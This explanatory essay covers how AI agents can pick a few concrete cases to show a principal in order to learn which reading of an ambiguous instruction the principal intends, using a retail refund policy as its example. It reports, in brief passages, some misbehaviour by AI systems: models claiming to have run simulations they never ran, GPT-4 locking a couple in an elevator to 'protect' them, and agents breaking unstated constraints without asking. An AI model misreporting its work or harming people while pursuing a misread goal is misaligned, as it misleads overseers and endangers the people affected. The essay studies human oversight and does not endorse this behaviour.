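# Choosing which concrete decisions to show a principal, and how few are enough to learn what the principal wants

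## What it means to refine an instruction by showing cases

An AI agent that works from a written instruction keeps meeting situations that the instruction's author never considered. One way to handle them is to describe a few to the author, ask what should happen in each, and infer from the answers which interpretation the author intended. This method draws on two older fields, active learning and preference elicitation. Active learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program chooses the examples it learns from. Preference elicitation is the study of how to find out what people want by asking well-chosen questions.

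The principal is the person or body the agents act for. A case is a concrete decision, real or hypothetical, with enough detail for the principal to judge it. A reading is an interpretation of the principal's instruction that settles what to do in every case.

Suppose a retailer's agents make 10,000 refund decisions a week under the instruction "refund late deliveries unless the customer is abusing the policy". The sentence looks complete, but it leaves three yes-or-no questions open:

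1. Do many earlier claims, on their own, count as abuse? This affects 500 decisions a week.
2. Does lateness run from the date promised at checkout, even if the carrier later announces a new one? This affects 800 decisions.
3. Does the instruction cover business accounts? This affects 10 decisions.

Three questions with two possible answers each give eight readings. Nothing initially favours any of them, so each has a probability of one in eight. If no order involves more than one of the questions, 1,310 decisions a week depend on the reading, and the other 8,690 are the same under all eight.

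### Why an instruction leaves cases open

Legal philosophers often illustrate the problem with an imaginary rule that bans vehicles from a park. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) revisits a 1958 debate about this rule between H.L.A. Hart and Lon Fuller. Hart held that such a rule has a core of clear applications, such as ordinary cars, surrounded by a "penumbra" of uncertain ones. Fuller challenged the core with the example of a military truck, in perfect working order, that some patriots want to put on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller thought nobody could tell whether the rule excluded it without asking what the rule was for.

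If Hart is right, the doubtful cases lie near the edge of what the words cover, where a careful drafter might look for them. Fuller's point is more awkward for anyone who writes instructions because, if he is right, even a case that seems clear from the wording can turn out to be open. For example, a customer with forty claims in a year looks like an abuser, but the claims may be legitimate if the local depot loses every third parcel.

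He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, find the same problem in the written principles that developers use to train language models. Ambiguity enters both when someone writes a rule and when someone applies it. Under "minimize harm", a model may count only physical harm, or it may also count emotional and reputational harm, and it may switch between the two unpredictably. In their illustration, GPT-4 controls an elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let humans come to harm through inaction. When a passenger says that the city is under lockdown because of a deadly virus, GPT-4 locks a couple in the elevator to keep them safe.

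Longer rulebooks have not solved this problem. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a trade-off between two values and gave them to twelve leading models. The models' behaviour diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of them. Three models then judged whether answers from OpenAI's models complied with OpenAI's own detailed specification. Any two judges agreed only about 70% of the time, largely because they interpreted the specification's principles differently. The requests were deliberately hard, so models would diverge less on ordinary ones.

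Agents rarely stop to ask when they meet such a gap. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 48 computer tasks, each in a complete version and in versions with some information ambiguous or missing. When the constraints were ambiguous, the agents finished 72% of the tasks, compared with 77% when they had full information, but they kept to the intended constraints in only 47% of runs, down from 99%. When the constraints were left out, they finished 78% and complied in 5%. Under three of the four harnesses (the software that feeds a model its context and runs its tools), the agents asked for clarification in roughly one underspecified run in ten. The test environments contained tempting forbidden tools, so compliance may be better elsewhere. Still, the refund agents could apply a wrong reading to hundreds of orders a week, and every order would look finished, so whoever builds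 the system has to design it to ask questions.

The principal could instead write a longer instruction, but people seem to find that harder than judging examples. In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), participants refined a model's instructions by reviewing and labelling concrete cases, and reported that this made it easier to find and state the boundaries of their own criteria. These reports are users' impressions and don't measure accuracy. They fit the refund example, where a manager who has no definition of "abuse" may still know at once what to do about a customer with nine claims.

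### Why the principal can judge only a few

Reviewing 10,000 decisions a week at one minute each would take about 167 hours, the full working time of four people. Users of coding agents already face long streams of approvals. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asked its user to approve each action. New users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from checking every step to stepping in when something looked wrong.

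A later study, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), gives the most direct evidence that people pay less attention as they review more prompts. Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the whole plans the agent presented. Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to do a coding exercise and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

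The study's design limits what we can conclude from these figures. Most of the prompts behind the 97% were probably for harmless commands, and approving a harmless command is correct. The testers worked in an artificial environment with no project of their own at stake. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares people who saw it early with people who saw it late. It doesn't track how any one person's attention changed. Anthropic published the results to support replacing most prompts in its own product with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

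Judging a well-chosen case is also a different task from the one the testers failed, which was to notice one bad item in a run of routine ones. People are poor at that for reasons that have little to do with AI. As targets in a visual search become rarer, searchers miss a much larger share of them, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites findings of it among trained radiologists and airport security staff. When a refund case splits the readings evenly, either answer is equally likely, so the principal judging it is not searching for something rare.

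Permission prompts also describe their cases poorly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and in 31 the user had faced an uninformative prompt. These prompts show a command but not its effects. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

The 39% rejection rate for plans is encouraging by comparison, because it suggests that people push back when they see something larger that bears on what they want. But a rejection rate does not measure accuracy, and plans may deserve rejection more often than commands do. Results from one kind of review also may not carry over to another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that researchers know little about whether developers who check an agent's code carefully give its permission requests the same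 scrutiny. Neither of Anthropic's studies tested whether principals give considered answers to a dozen hard cases. Keeping the number of cases small avoids the range in which the testers did worst, but it cannot guarantee attention, since even the early testers missed five in six dangerous commands.

Attention can also decline over a much longer period than one session. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their line-by-line comments fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects over the same period, so growing leniency in general does not explain the change. The rise followed each reviewer's experience rather than the date, so steady improvement in the agents is an unlikely explanation too.

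Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing an agent not only tires people but makes them worse at it: "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation: the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less ready the operator is when the system needs a human. Repeated prompts add "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. If developers treat those approvals as a sign of success, training can push the agent towards confident summaries that are easy to skim. The problem is more immediate for a procedure that learns from a principal's answers, because one careless answer about repeat claimants can misdirect 500 decisions a week.

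Their remedies suit such a procedure well. They would reserve scarce expert attention for decisions that need human judgement. They would have an agent finish a logical unit of work and present it as a batch, so that the reviewer can weigh related actions together. They also suggest that reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, to prevent anchoring. For the refund agents, this means showing the order without a proposed verdict.

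The work is a position paper, and some of its evidence on AI is early or self-reported. Mitchell and colleagues address the objection that people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They answer that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, while an agent needs the user to authorize actions in the middle of a plan that the user must keep in mind. If the strain comes from making decisions mid-plan, a few self-contained cases should be easier to handle than a stream of approvals.

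### The query loop

The procedure itself is short:

1. Hold several readings, with a probability for each.
2. Choose a case from the pool, the set of candidate cases.
3. Show it to the principal and record the answer. This is one query.
4. Raise the probability of the readings that fit the answer and lower the others.
5. Repeat until a further question is no longer worth the principal's time.

The fourth step uses Bayes' rule. It multiplies each reading's probability by the probability that reading gave to the principal's answer, then rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the posterior. Suppose the principal refunds a customer whose only problem is a long record of claims. Four of the eight readings treat such a record as abuse and give a refund no chance, so their probabilities drop to zero, and those of the other four rise to one in four each. The readings consistent with every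 answer so far form the version space.

Entropy measures how much uncertainty is left, in bits. For a coin that lands heads with probability p, it is −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p). A fair coin has ½ + ½ = 1 bit of entropy, as does a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only about 0.47 bits, because its result is mostly predictable. Eight equally likely readings have log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and the four left after the answer about the long record have 2. Expected information gain (EIG) is the average number of bits by which an answer would reduce uncertainty about the reading. Asking about the long record has an EIG of 1 bit, since either answer leaves four readings.

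*Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) compares active learning, in which the learner chooses its cases, with passive learning, in which it gets them at random. In a toy problem with 400 points in two groups, a model trained on 30 random labels classified 70% of the remaining points correctly, while one trained on 30 labels chosen where it was least certain reached 90%. The gap was smaller when the task was to tell real baseball posts from hockey posts. After 30 labels, active learning reached 81% and passive learning 73%. The survey also describes a region of uncertainty, the set of cases on which the hypotheses that fit the labels so far (the version space) still disagree. Asking about a case outside that region cannot rule out any of those hypotheses.

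Error, written ε (epsilon), is the share of decisions on which the learned reading differs from what the principal wants. A reading that is wrong only about repeat claimants has an error of 500 in 10,000, or 5%. The error is 8% if the reading is wrong only about the promised date, and 0.1% if it is wrong only about business accounts. Query complexity is the number of answers a procedure needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated confidence, such as an error below 1% with 95% confidence.

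Much of the theory depends on whether the list of candidate readings includes the right one. The realizable setting assumes that one candidate reading matches every answer the principal would give, while the agnostic setting doesn't assume this. For example, the retailer's manager might count many earlier claims as abuse only when the order is expensive, and none of the eight readings contains that rule.

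### Seven cases for the refund agents

The retailer's pool contains seven cases that differ in what an answer can teach.

| Case | What the principal sees | What the answer can settle |
|---|---|---|
| A | A clearly late parcel; a private customer with nine earlier claims and no other sign of abuse | Question 1 |
| B | The same situation with another customer, who has eleven earlier claims | Question 1 |
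| C | A parcel that came after the promised date but before the carrier's revised date; no earlier claims | Question 2 |
| D | A clearly late parcel for a business account; no earlier claims | Question 3 |
| E | A driver who came on time, found nobody in and returned four days later | Nothing: the principal is torn 50/50 under every reading |
| F | A joint claim that fails only if all three questions go against the claimants | Everything if the principal refuses, since only one reading in eight leads to refusal; otherwise very little |
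| G | A case like A, but with conflicting records about whose claims they were | Question 1, with an answer that is wrong 10% of the time |

A and B are each useful alone, but after a reliable answer to one, the other adds nothing. C and D each split the eight readings in half, as A does, but 800 decisions a week depend on C's question and 10 on D's.

E differs in kind from the ambiguities in questions 1 to 3, because there the retailer's principal has a view that the instruction failed to convey, while on E the principal has no view yet. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) likewise separates a settled intention expressed in ambiguous words from an intention that has not yet formed. Its invented example is a manager who asks a colleague to "look into" a client's account, rejects the risk analysis that comes back, and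 cannot say what was wanted instead. Better wording would not have helped, because the manager had not yet worked out what to ask for. The principal's answer to E would be arbitrary for the same reason, so it carries no information about how to read the instruction.

The update after G should be softer than the update after A. If the principal says "refund", the four readings that agree share a probability of 0.9, or 0.225 each, and the other four keep 0.025 each. A procedure that eliminated those four, as it safely could after A, would discard the principal's true reading one time in ten.

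## Listing the rival readings and collecting candidate cases

Before a procedure can score any case, it needs a list of possible readings of the instruction and a pool of cases it could show the principal. Gaps in either are hard to notice later. The principal's answers can't raise the probability of a reading that isn't on the list, and they won't show whether the instruction covers business accounts if no case in the pool involves one.

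### Three ways to write down a reading

The refund example uses an explicit list of rules, where each reading is a set of answers to the three open questions. This form is the easiest to work with because anyone can check what a reading implies for a given order, and Bayes' rule needs only eight numbers. But each further yes-or-no question doubles the list, and twenty questions give more than a million readings. A builder can often store one probability per question instead. This works as long as the principal's answer to each case bears on a single question, as it does for cases A, C and D. It fails for case F, where a refund rules out one combination of answers, which separate probabilities cannot record.

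Rules also deal badly with matters of degree. "Many earlier claims" has to become a number, and every possible cut-off is another reading.

A weighted sum of features handles degree better. Each feature of an order gets a weight, and the total is the order's utility, a score for how strongly it deserves a refund:

U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The x's are the features, the w's are the weights, and a reading is a set of weights. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for a traveller's taste in flights. Each of the four features (departure time, duration, stops and price) has a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, which allows up to 625 readings.

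To learn from answers, the procedure also needs the probability of each answer under each reading. For a choice between two options, the usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(X chosen over Y) = e^(U_X) / (e^(U_X) + e^(U_Y)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U_X − U_Y))

The probability that the principal picks one option over another depends only on the difference in their utilities. It is 50% when the utilities are equal and about 95% for the better option when the gap is 3, so under this model, the principal makes mistakes mostly when two options are close. Multiplying the gap by a constant makes the modeled principal more or less decisive.

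Suppose every reading adds 0.5 to an order's score for each day it is late, but a strict reading subtracts 0.3 for each of the customer's earlier claims and a lenient one subtracts 0.1. The principal sees order X, four days late from a customer with two claims, and order Y, six days late from a customer with seven. Under the strict reading, X scores 1.4 and Y scores 0.9, so the principal has a 62% chance of choosing X. Under the lenient reading, X scores 1.8 and Y scores 2.3, so the chance is 38%. If both readings start at 50% and the principal picks X, the strict one rises to 62%. One such choice moves the posterior much less than a reliable answer to case A does.

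A weighted sum can't express every preference. Stanford's *Action*, a textbook chapter on learning from preferences, points out that people may favour a middle value, stop caring beyond some point, or respond to a combination of attributes. The manager who counts earlier claims as abuse only on expensive orders is responding to a combination. If the weights on claims and price are fixed, enough claims will cause even a cheap order to be refused. A builder can add a feature for the combination, but only after thinking of it. The chapter also describes a more flexible alternative, the Gaussian process, which assumes only that similar items have similar utilities. It can fit almost any smooth pattern, but a manager could not read the result as a policy.

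Free text can express the manager's rule directly, as in "treat a long claims record as abuse only if the order is expensive". A language model can generate many such interpretations from the instruction alone. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) use a free-text profile to describe a film viewer, with entries such as favourite directors and "limited interest" in animated musical dramas. They trained a model to rebuild the profile by asking general questions before specific ones.

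Readings written in free text don't come with probabilities. The list is never complete, and a sentence like "be reasonable with loyal customers" doesn't settle what to do with any particular order. Equal starting weights would also favor duplicated ideas. If a model writes ten readings and six paraphrase one idea, that idea would start with 60% of the probability. Merging readings that lead to the same verdict on every case in the pool removes this problem.

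In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) had language models play Twenty Questions about animals with an open-ended list of candidates. After every answer the model dropped some candidates and added others, much as the BED-LLM system does with its hypotheses. Filbry and colleagues call this a necessary departure from strict Bayesian updating, since Bayes' rule has no step for adding a hypothesis partway through.

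### Whether language models can do the updating

When the readings are free text, the obvious way to get probabilities is to ask a language model, but smaller models do this poorly without training. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained models to imitate an ideal Bayesian assistant, and Tsvilodub and colleagues examined those models more closely. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and is then shown which one the user wanted. Before this training, Gemma-2 9B, a small open model, matched the ideal assistant about a third of the time, which is chance. Training on the users' true choices raised this to 69%, and training on the ideal assistant's recommendations instead raised it to 84%.

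Learning from the Bayesian assistant worked better than learning from the right answers, even though the assistant is sometimes wrong. A likely reason is that the right answer in round one reflects a preference nobody could have known yet, while the assistant's recommendation reflects only the evidence so far. The model that learned from the Bayesian assistant also made more sensible mistakes. When it was wrong, it put an average probability of 52% on the ideal assistant's second choice and 17% on its last.

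Filbry and colleagues tested newer models without special training, first checking whether their stated probabilities were coherent. A model that gives 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to the only alternative is incoherent, because someone who bought both bets at those prices would pay 1.10 to receive 1. When the researchers asked about related events in separate chats, almost every model broke almost every probability rule they tested in more than half of the scenarios. Within a single chat, violations fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in thirty for the open model Gemma-4-31B.

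The next test was whether the models updated correctly on evidence. Without a reasoning mode, all of them drifted far from Bayes' rule within a few observations, and their final probability for the right hypothesis was at least 30 percentage points below an ideal Bayesian's. With reasoning switched on, they computed simple posteriors almost exactly, and Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions in the animal game. Reasoning alone was not enough for harder problems that required numerical simulation, and models sometimes reported the output of simulations they had never run. Given a Python environment, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal Bayesian.

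The animal game is the closest of these tests to free-text readings, but it measures only whether a model is self-consistent. The researchers checked whether the model's final beliefs followed from its own probabilities for each answer. A model could pass and still be wrong about what "late" means to this retailer.

*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes another way beliefs can fail. It builds on earlier evidence that language models violate the martingale property, which Bayesian learning must satisfy when the order of the data doesn't matter. Under this property, today's probability equals the average of the probabilities one expects to hold after the next observation. The answer to case A, for instance, will move each reading's probability from one in eight to either one in four or zero, which still average one in eight. If a model's probabilities drift while no answers are coming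 in, the change isn't based on real evidence.

An agent may also report coherent figures that have little to do with what it does. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests whether the figures are coherent separately from whether they guide the agent's choices, since an agent can also act on beliefs that break the rules of probability.

The safest arrangement for the refund agents is to keep the readings and their probabilities in a file. The language model estimates only how likely each answer is under each reading, and ordinary code does the multiplication. Filbry and colleagues think modern reasoning models may no longer need such a strict division of labour, but they would still keep an explicit record of beliefs so that it persists between conversations and people can inspect it.

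### Where the cases come from

Logged decisions are the natural first source of cases. The principal can make sense of them because they are real, and their frequencies show which questions matter most. But they cover rare cases poorly. Only 10 of the retailer's 10,000 weekly decisions involve business accounts, so a random sample of 200 has about an 18% chance of containing one. Raising that chance to 95% would take a sample of roughly 3,000. A builder who already suspects that business accounts raise a question can search the logs for them, but a sample will seldom reveal a question that nobody thought of.

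Logs may also be unavailable. A new system has none, and Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *EDGEGEN*, note that privacy often puts real production logs out of reach. Their system, built at the software company SAP, writes cases to order:

1. A language model extracts the five most important rules from the agent's policy document.
2. The system lists every combination of rules that a request might break, at most 32, and removes combinations that contradict each other.
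3. A database agent looks for records that fit the chosen combination, such as a particular customer and booking.
4. A language model writes the request and the response the policy requires.
5. A checker confirms that the records support the story and that the response is possible, and discards the case otherwise.

In one example from Abichandani and colleagues, the same airline cancellation request may deserve approval or denial depending on the booking's database record. They use the cases to train and test agents, so every case comes with an expected answer, whereas a query to a principal needs a case whose answer is still open. The method still works if the builder combines unresolved questions instead of known rules. For the refund policy, combining all three questions gives case F. The final check is also worth keeping, although it cannot guarantee that the extracted rules match what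 the policy's author meant.

A well-known experiment shows the risk of writing cases near a suspected boundary. In 1992 Kevin Lang and Eric Baum had a learning algorithm generate images of handwritten characters and asked people to identify them. Settles recounts that many of the images were artificial hybrids with no recognisable symbol. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) describes a typical one as a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7. People answered so inconsistently that the attempt failed.

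The algorithm produced blurs because it favored informative cases. According to Stanford's glossary of preference learning, a single comparison under the Bradley-Terry model carries the most information about a utility when its outcome is close to 50/50. But people judge these close cases least reliably. Angluin and colleagues cite studies in cognitive psychology showing that people are quite inconsistent about where exactly a concept ends.

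Synthesised queries have worked well when the answer did not come from a person. Settles describes a "robot scientist" that designed and ran its own yeast experiments in a laboratory. Even a strange experiment gave a clear answer, because the yeast either grew or didn't. The robot spent about a third as much on materials as a strategy of always running the cheapest experiment, and about a hundredth as much as one that chose at random.

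A language model asked for borderline refund cases is less likely to write gibberish than a fluent case that could never happen, such as a parcel that arrives before the customer orders it, or one so finely balanced that the principal's answer would change the next day. One remedy is to start from a real order and change a single fact. For example, copying a private customer's late delivery and changing only the account type gives a believable test of question 3.

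Simulation is a middle option between taking cases from logs and inventing them. Language models play the people the agents deal with, and cases emerge from the exchange. An hour of simulation can produce odd requests that would take months to arrive on their own, but those requests reflect the designers' assumptions about how people behave. The share of simulated cases, altered orders and written cases in the pool doesn't show how often such cases occur in practice, so the builder should record where each case came from.

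### What to ask of the principal

The form of the answer affects both how much work the principal does and how much the agents learn.

| The principal... | Effort | What the answer can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| approves or refuses | Read one case | Which side of the line it falls on | Why |
| chooses between two | Read and weigh two cases | Which has the stronger claim | Whether either deserves a refund |
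| edits a draft | Read the draft and rewrite part of it | The exact change wanted, including options nobody listed | Why, and whether the rest was approved or overlooked |
| gives a reason | Put a judgement into words | A rule for many cases, or a missing reading | What the words mean in the next case |

Approving or refusing an order yields at most one bit of information, as does choosing between two options. People often find comparing two options easier than judging one on its own, and in some problems comparisons also reduce the number of queries. But in the Bradley-Terry formula, adding the same amount to every order's utility leaves every comparison unchanged, so comparisons alone can rank the orders perfectly without revealing where refunds should stop. Finding that point requires at least a few approve-or-refuse answers.

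An edit can reveal an option that none of the eight readings contained, such as when the manager changes "refund refused" to "offer a voucher". But principals must see a draft to edit it, so they lose the protection against anchoring that comes from giving their own view first.

A reason can give as much information as several ordinary answers. For example, the reply "Refund it, we never hold claims alone against anyone, and the date at checkout is the one that counts" settles two questions. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) formalizes this for flight booking by updating the probabilities of different feature weights after each thing the user says. It then uses the estimate to choose among flights the user has never discussed. But reasons are also instructions, and they can be ambiguous in the same way as the original instruction.

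Principals should also be able to say "I don't know", and researchers disagree on what that answer means. Angluin and colleagues let the learner classify such cases however it likes, because if a person can't tell whether a blur is a 5 or a 7, either label will do. Montazeralghaem and colleagues have their simulated users give this answer when the profile contains no relevant preference. In *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany*, Huang, Li and colleagues treat the uncertainty as temporary, with people abstaining on difficult cases until they have seen enough to decide. Case E fits the first two accounts. A manager who is still working out a view on repeat claimants fits the last, and the agents should bring that case back later. Offering "either is fine" and "not sure yet" as separate answers would let the agents distinguish the two situations.

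### DoubleAgents: answers that become rules

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DoubleAgents*, combine simulated cases, questions and stored answers in one working system. It helps an academic organise a seminar series, a job that consists largely of emailing busy people and handling their replies. A run goes as follows:

1. The organiser enters the goal, the speakers and the dates, uploads some old emails, and describes how each speaker tends to behave. The system starts with six general policies in plain language, including one on when to stop chasing someone.
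2. A coordination agent summarises progress, picks the policies that apply and proposes a plan. The organiser can approve it, edit it or ask for another.
3. The agent drafts the emails. Language models playing the speakers reply, and a simulated day takes a minute or two.
4. An edge-case detector compares each reply with the policies. If none covers it, the agent stops and asks the organiser what to do.
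5. The system stores the answer as a "stop hook" and adds a matching policy. It also summarises the organiser's edits and uses them in later drafts.

In the paper's walkthrough, a professor asks to speak over Zoom, which no policy mentions. The organiser types "Zoom is allowed", and from then on the system can handle such requests by itself.

Adopting a general rule from one answer is efficient but risky. The organiser's answer could mean Zoom for everyone, for senior speakers, or for this professor only, and the system doesn't ask about a second case that would tell these readings apart. In another example, the user wants the professor to come in person because the audience may be large. If the stored rule leaves out that reason, the system will also turn away someone who wants to join a small workshop remotely.

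In a test on 100 scenarios, the detector was right 79% of the time with instructions alone, 88% with examples added, and 93% with both examples and the current policies. These figures don't separate needless questions from missed ones, which affect the principal very differently. The detector also checks only for gaps in coverage, so it won't flag cases where a policy seems to apply but the agent has misunderstood it, such as Fuller's military truck.

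In the user study, ten people from the researchers' university, all aged 21 to 30 and daily users of generative AI, scheduled four simulated speakers on each of two consecutive days. Between the first and second sessions, their self-rated reliance on the system rose from 4.90 to 5.75 out of 7, and perceived alignment with their values rose from 5.50 to 6.12. Reported effort fell from 3.20 to 1.88, which was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Over the whole study, their willingness to let the system draft and send emails without them rose from about 3 to 4.3, but their comfort barely changed for emails asking a speaker to clarify something.

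These results show that people can build up a set of rules by answering cases and that they like doing it, but not that the rules were right. Every figure is a self-report, there was no comparison group, and a second session with any software tends to feel easier. Some of the gain in comfort could even come from declining attention, which *Habituation at the Gate* found among code reviewers. One participant said they now skimmed the system's other features because it flagged unusual cases. A stronger test would have given participants fresh cases on the second day and compared their decisions with the system's.

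The three deployments used real email and lasted 4 to 12 days. One doctoral student ran two of them and another ran the third, and together they invited 27 speakers. Both students had first spent at least two hours refining policies in simulations based on the real candidates. They said the system saved effort and that what it had learned carried over to predictable situations. Live replies still forced changes, though, and one student returned to simulation because "real life is super complex". The students kept the right to approve every action, so the deployments did not test how the stored rules would perform unsupervised.

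## Picking the next case by uncertainty or by disagreement

Once the agents have a list of readings and a pool of cases, they need a rule for choosing which case to ask about. Two of the oldest and simplest rules are uncertainty sampling, which selects the case whose answer is hardest to predict, and disagreement sampling, which selects a case on which the remaining readings give different verdicts. The two rules often select the same case, but they select different ones when the principal has no settled view.

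### Uncertainty sampling

David Lewis and William Gale introduced uncertainty sampling in 1994, and Settles describes it as perhaps the simplest and most common approach. It chooses the next case in the query loop as follows:

1. For every case in the pool, compute the probability of each possible answer. With several readings, this is the average of their predictions, weighted by the posterior.
2. Turn those probabilities into a score for uncertainty.
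3. Query the most uncertain case, then score the rest again with the updated posterior.

Step 2 usually relies on one of these scores:

- Least confidence = 1 − P(most likely answer)
- Margin = P(most likely answer) − P(second most likely answer), where a smaller margin means more uncertainty
- Entropy = −Σ P(answer) log₂ P(answer)

If the principal can only approve or refuse, all three rank the cases in the same order, with a 50/50 prediction at the top. They can differ once there is a third answer. Suppose the principal may also offer a voucher:

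| Order | Refund | Voucher | Refusal | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| K | 45% | 40% | 15% | 0.55 | 0.05 | 1.46 |
| L | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.50 |

Margin picks J, least confidence picks K and entropy picks L, but in practice the choice may matter little. *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (Bui, Maifeld-Carucci and Liu, 2025) compared several selection methods on four sets of images. On all four, models trained on least-confidence and margin queries finished within half a percentage point of each other.

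Averaging over the readings in step 1 matters more. Many machine-learning systems keep only one fitted model, and an agent could keep only its favourite reading. Under any single reading, the answers to A, B, C, D and F are certain, so all five score zero. Only G, with 0.47 bits, and E, with 1 bit, score higher. The agent would therefore begin with E, even though E is the only case that can teach it nothing.

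### Disagreement and the region where readings differ

In 1994, David Cohn, Les Atlas and Richard Ladner built an algorithm that asks only about cases in the region of uncertainty, also called the region of disagreement. It handles cases one at a time, as they arrive:

1. Take the next case.
2. If every reading in the version space gives the same verdict, move on without asking.
3. Otherwise, ask the principal and drop every reading that gave a different verdict.

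With this algorithm, the agents would ask only three questions about the retailer's orders. At the start, 1,310 of every 10,000 orders fall in the region, so the first question comes after about eight orders. It most likely concerns the promised date. If so, the region shrinks to 510 orders in 10,000, and the second question comes after about twenty more. Only one order in 1,000 involves a business account, so the agents process about 1,000 orders on average before they can ask the last question. A passive learner would need the principal's verdict on all of those orders to learn the same three things.

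The algorithm doesn't use probabilities, so a poor starting estimate can't affect it. But it treats every case in the region alike, so it would query F if F arrived first, even though the likely answer removes only one reading in eight. It also can't tolerate wrong answers, which makes a case like G risky. The number of queries depends on how quickly the region shrinks, which theorists measure with the disagreement coefficient.

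Finding the exact region of disagreement takes a lot of computation when there are many possible readings. Settles reports that Cohn and colleagues approximated it for neural networks by combining the "most specific" and "most general" models that fit the labels. For the retailer, these would be the strictest and most lenient surviving readings. If an order gets a refund under both, it also gets one under every reading between them.

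Query by committee, which Sebastian Seung and colleagues proposed in 1992, replaces the full version space with a sample. The agents draw a few readings from the posterior, let each one vote on every case, and ask about the case with the most divided vote. Vote entropy measures the division:

Vote entropy = −Σ (V/C) log₂ (V/C)

C is the number of readings on the committee, V is the number of votes for an answer, and the sum runs over the possible answers. Settles reports that committees of two or three have worked well. With only eight readings, though, there is little reason to sample rather than use them all. Three readings drawn at random would agree on A 25% of the time, which would hide a question that affects 500 decisions a week.

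### The seven refund cases scored both ways

The committee in the table consists of all eight readings, which are equally likely. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the agents' averaged prediction.

| Case | Chance of a refund | Predictive entropy | Votes (refund–refuse) | Vote entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | 50% | 1 bit | 4–4 | 1 bit |
| E | 50% | 1 bit | None: all eight predict even odds | 0 |
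| F | 87.5% | 0.54 bits | 7–1 | 0.54 bits |
| G | 50% | 1 bit | 4–4 | 1 bit |

Predictive entropy gives A and E the same score. The agents can't predict the answer to A because they don't know which reading is right, and they would learn this from the answer, but they can't predict the answer to E because the principal is torn. Machine-learning researchers call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic and the second aleatoric. Vote entropy separates the two here because all the readings agree on E.

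E's score of zero depends on how the committee treats a reading that predicts even odds. If each such reading voted at random, the votes on E would usually split and the case would look informative, so a builder should count these readings as abstaining.

Vote entropy has a different weakness. It scores the murky G as highly as the clean A, because a vote records only which way a reading leans and ignores the 10% error rate. Settles describes a measure that uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to compare each committee member's probabilities with the committee's average. This measure gives G about half the score of A, and it equals the expected information gain when the committee includes every reading.

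Rescoring after every answer avoids asking duplicates. Once the principal answers A, the score for B drops to zero under both methods. But E keeps its full bit of predictive entropy however the principal answers the other cases. Answers to A, C and D would settle the three open questions and bring vote entropy to zero for the whole pool, but uncertainty sampling would still pick E and then G.

Neither method distinguishes C from D, although C affects 800 decisions a week and D affects 10. Settles describes a remedy called information density, which multiplies a case's score by its average similarity to the rest of the pool. If two orders count as similar only when they depend on the same question, then over a week's orders C's score becomes 0.08, A's 0.05 and D's 0.001. The weights make sense only if the pool reflects how often each kind of order occurs, so the builder should compute them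 from logged orders, not invented ones.

### Confidence intervals that straddle zero

When a reading is a set of feature weights, there are too many possible readings to count votes. The agents can instead estimate the weights from the answers so far and put a confidence interval around each prediction. *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) argues that most existing methods use the wrong property of these intervals.

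They study choices between two responses to the same prompt under the Bradley-Terry model. Each pair's score is the first response's utility minus the second's, so a positive score means people tend to prefer the first. The goal is to get the sign of every score right.

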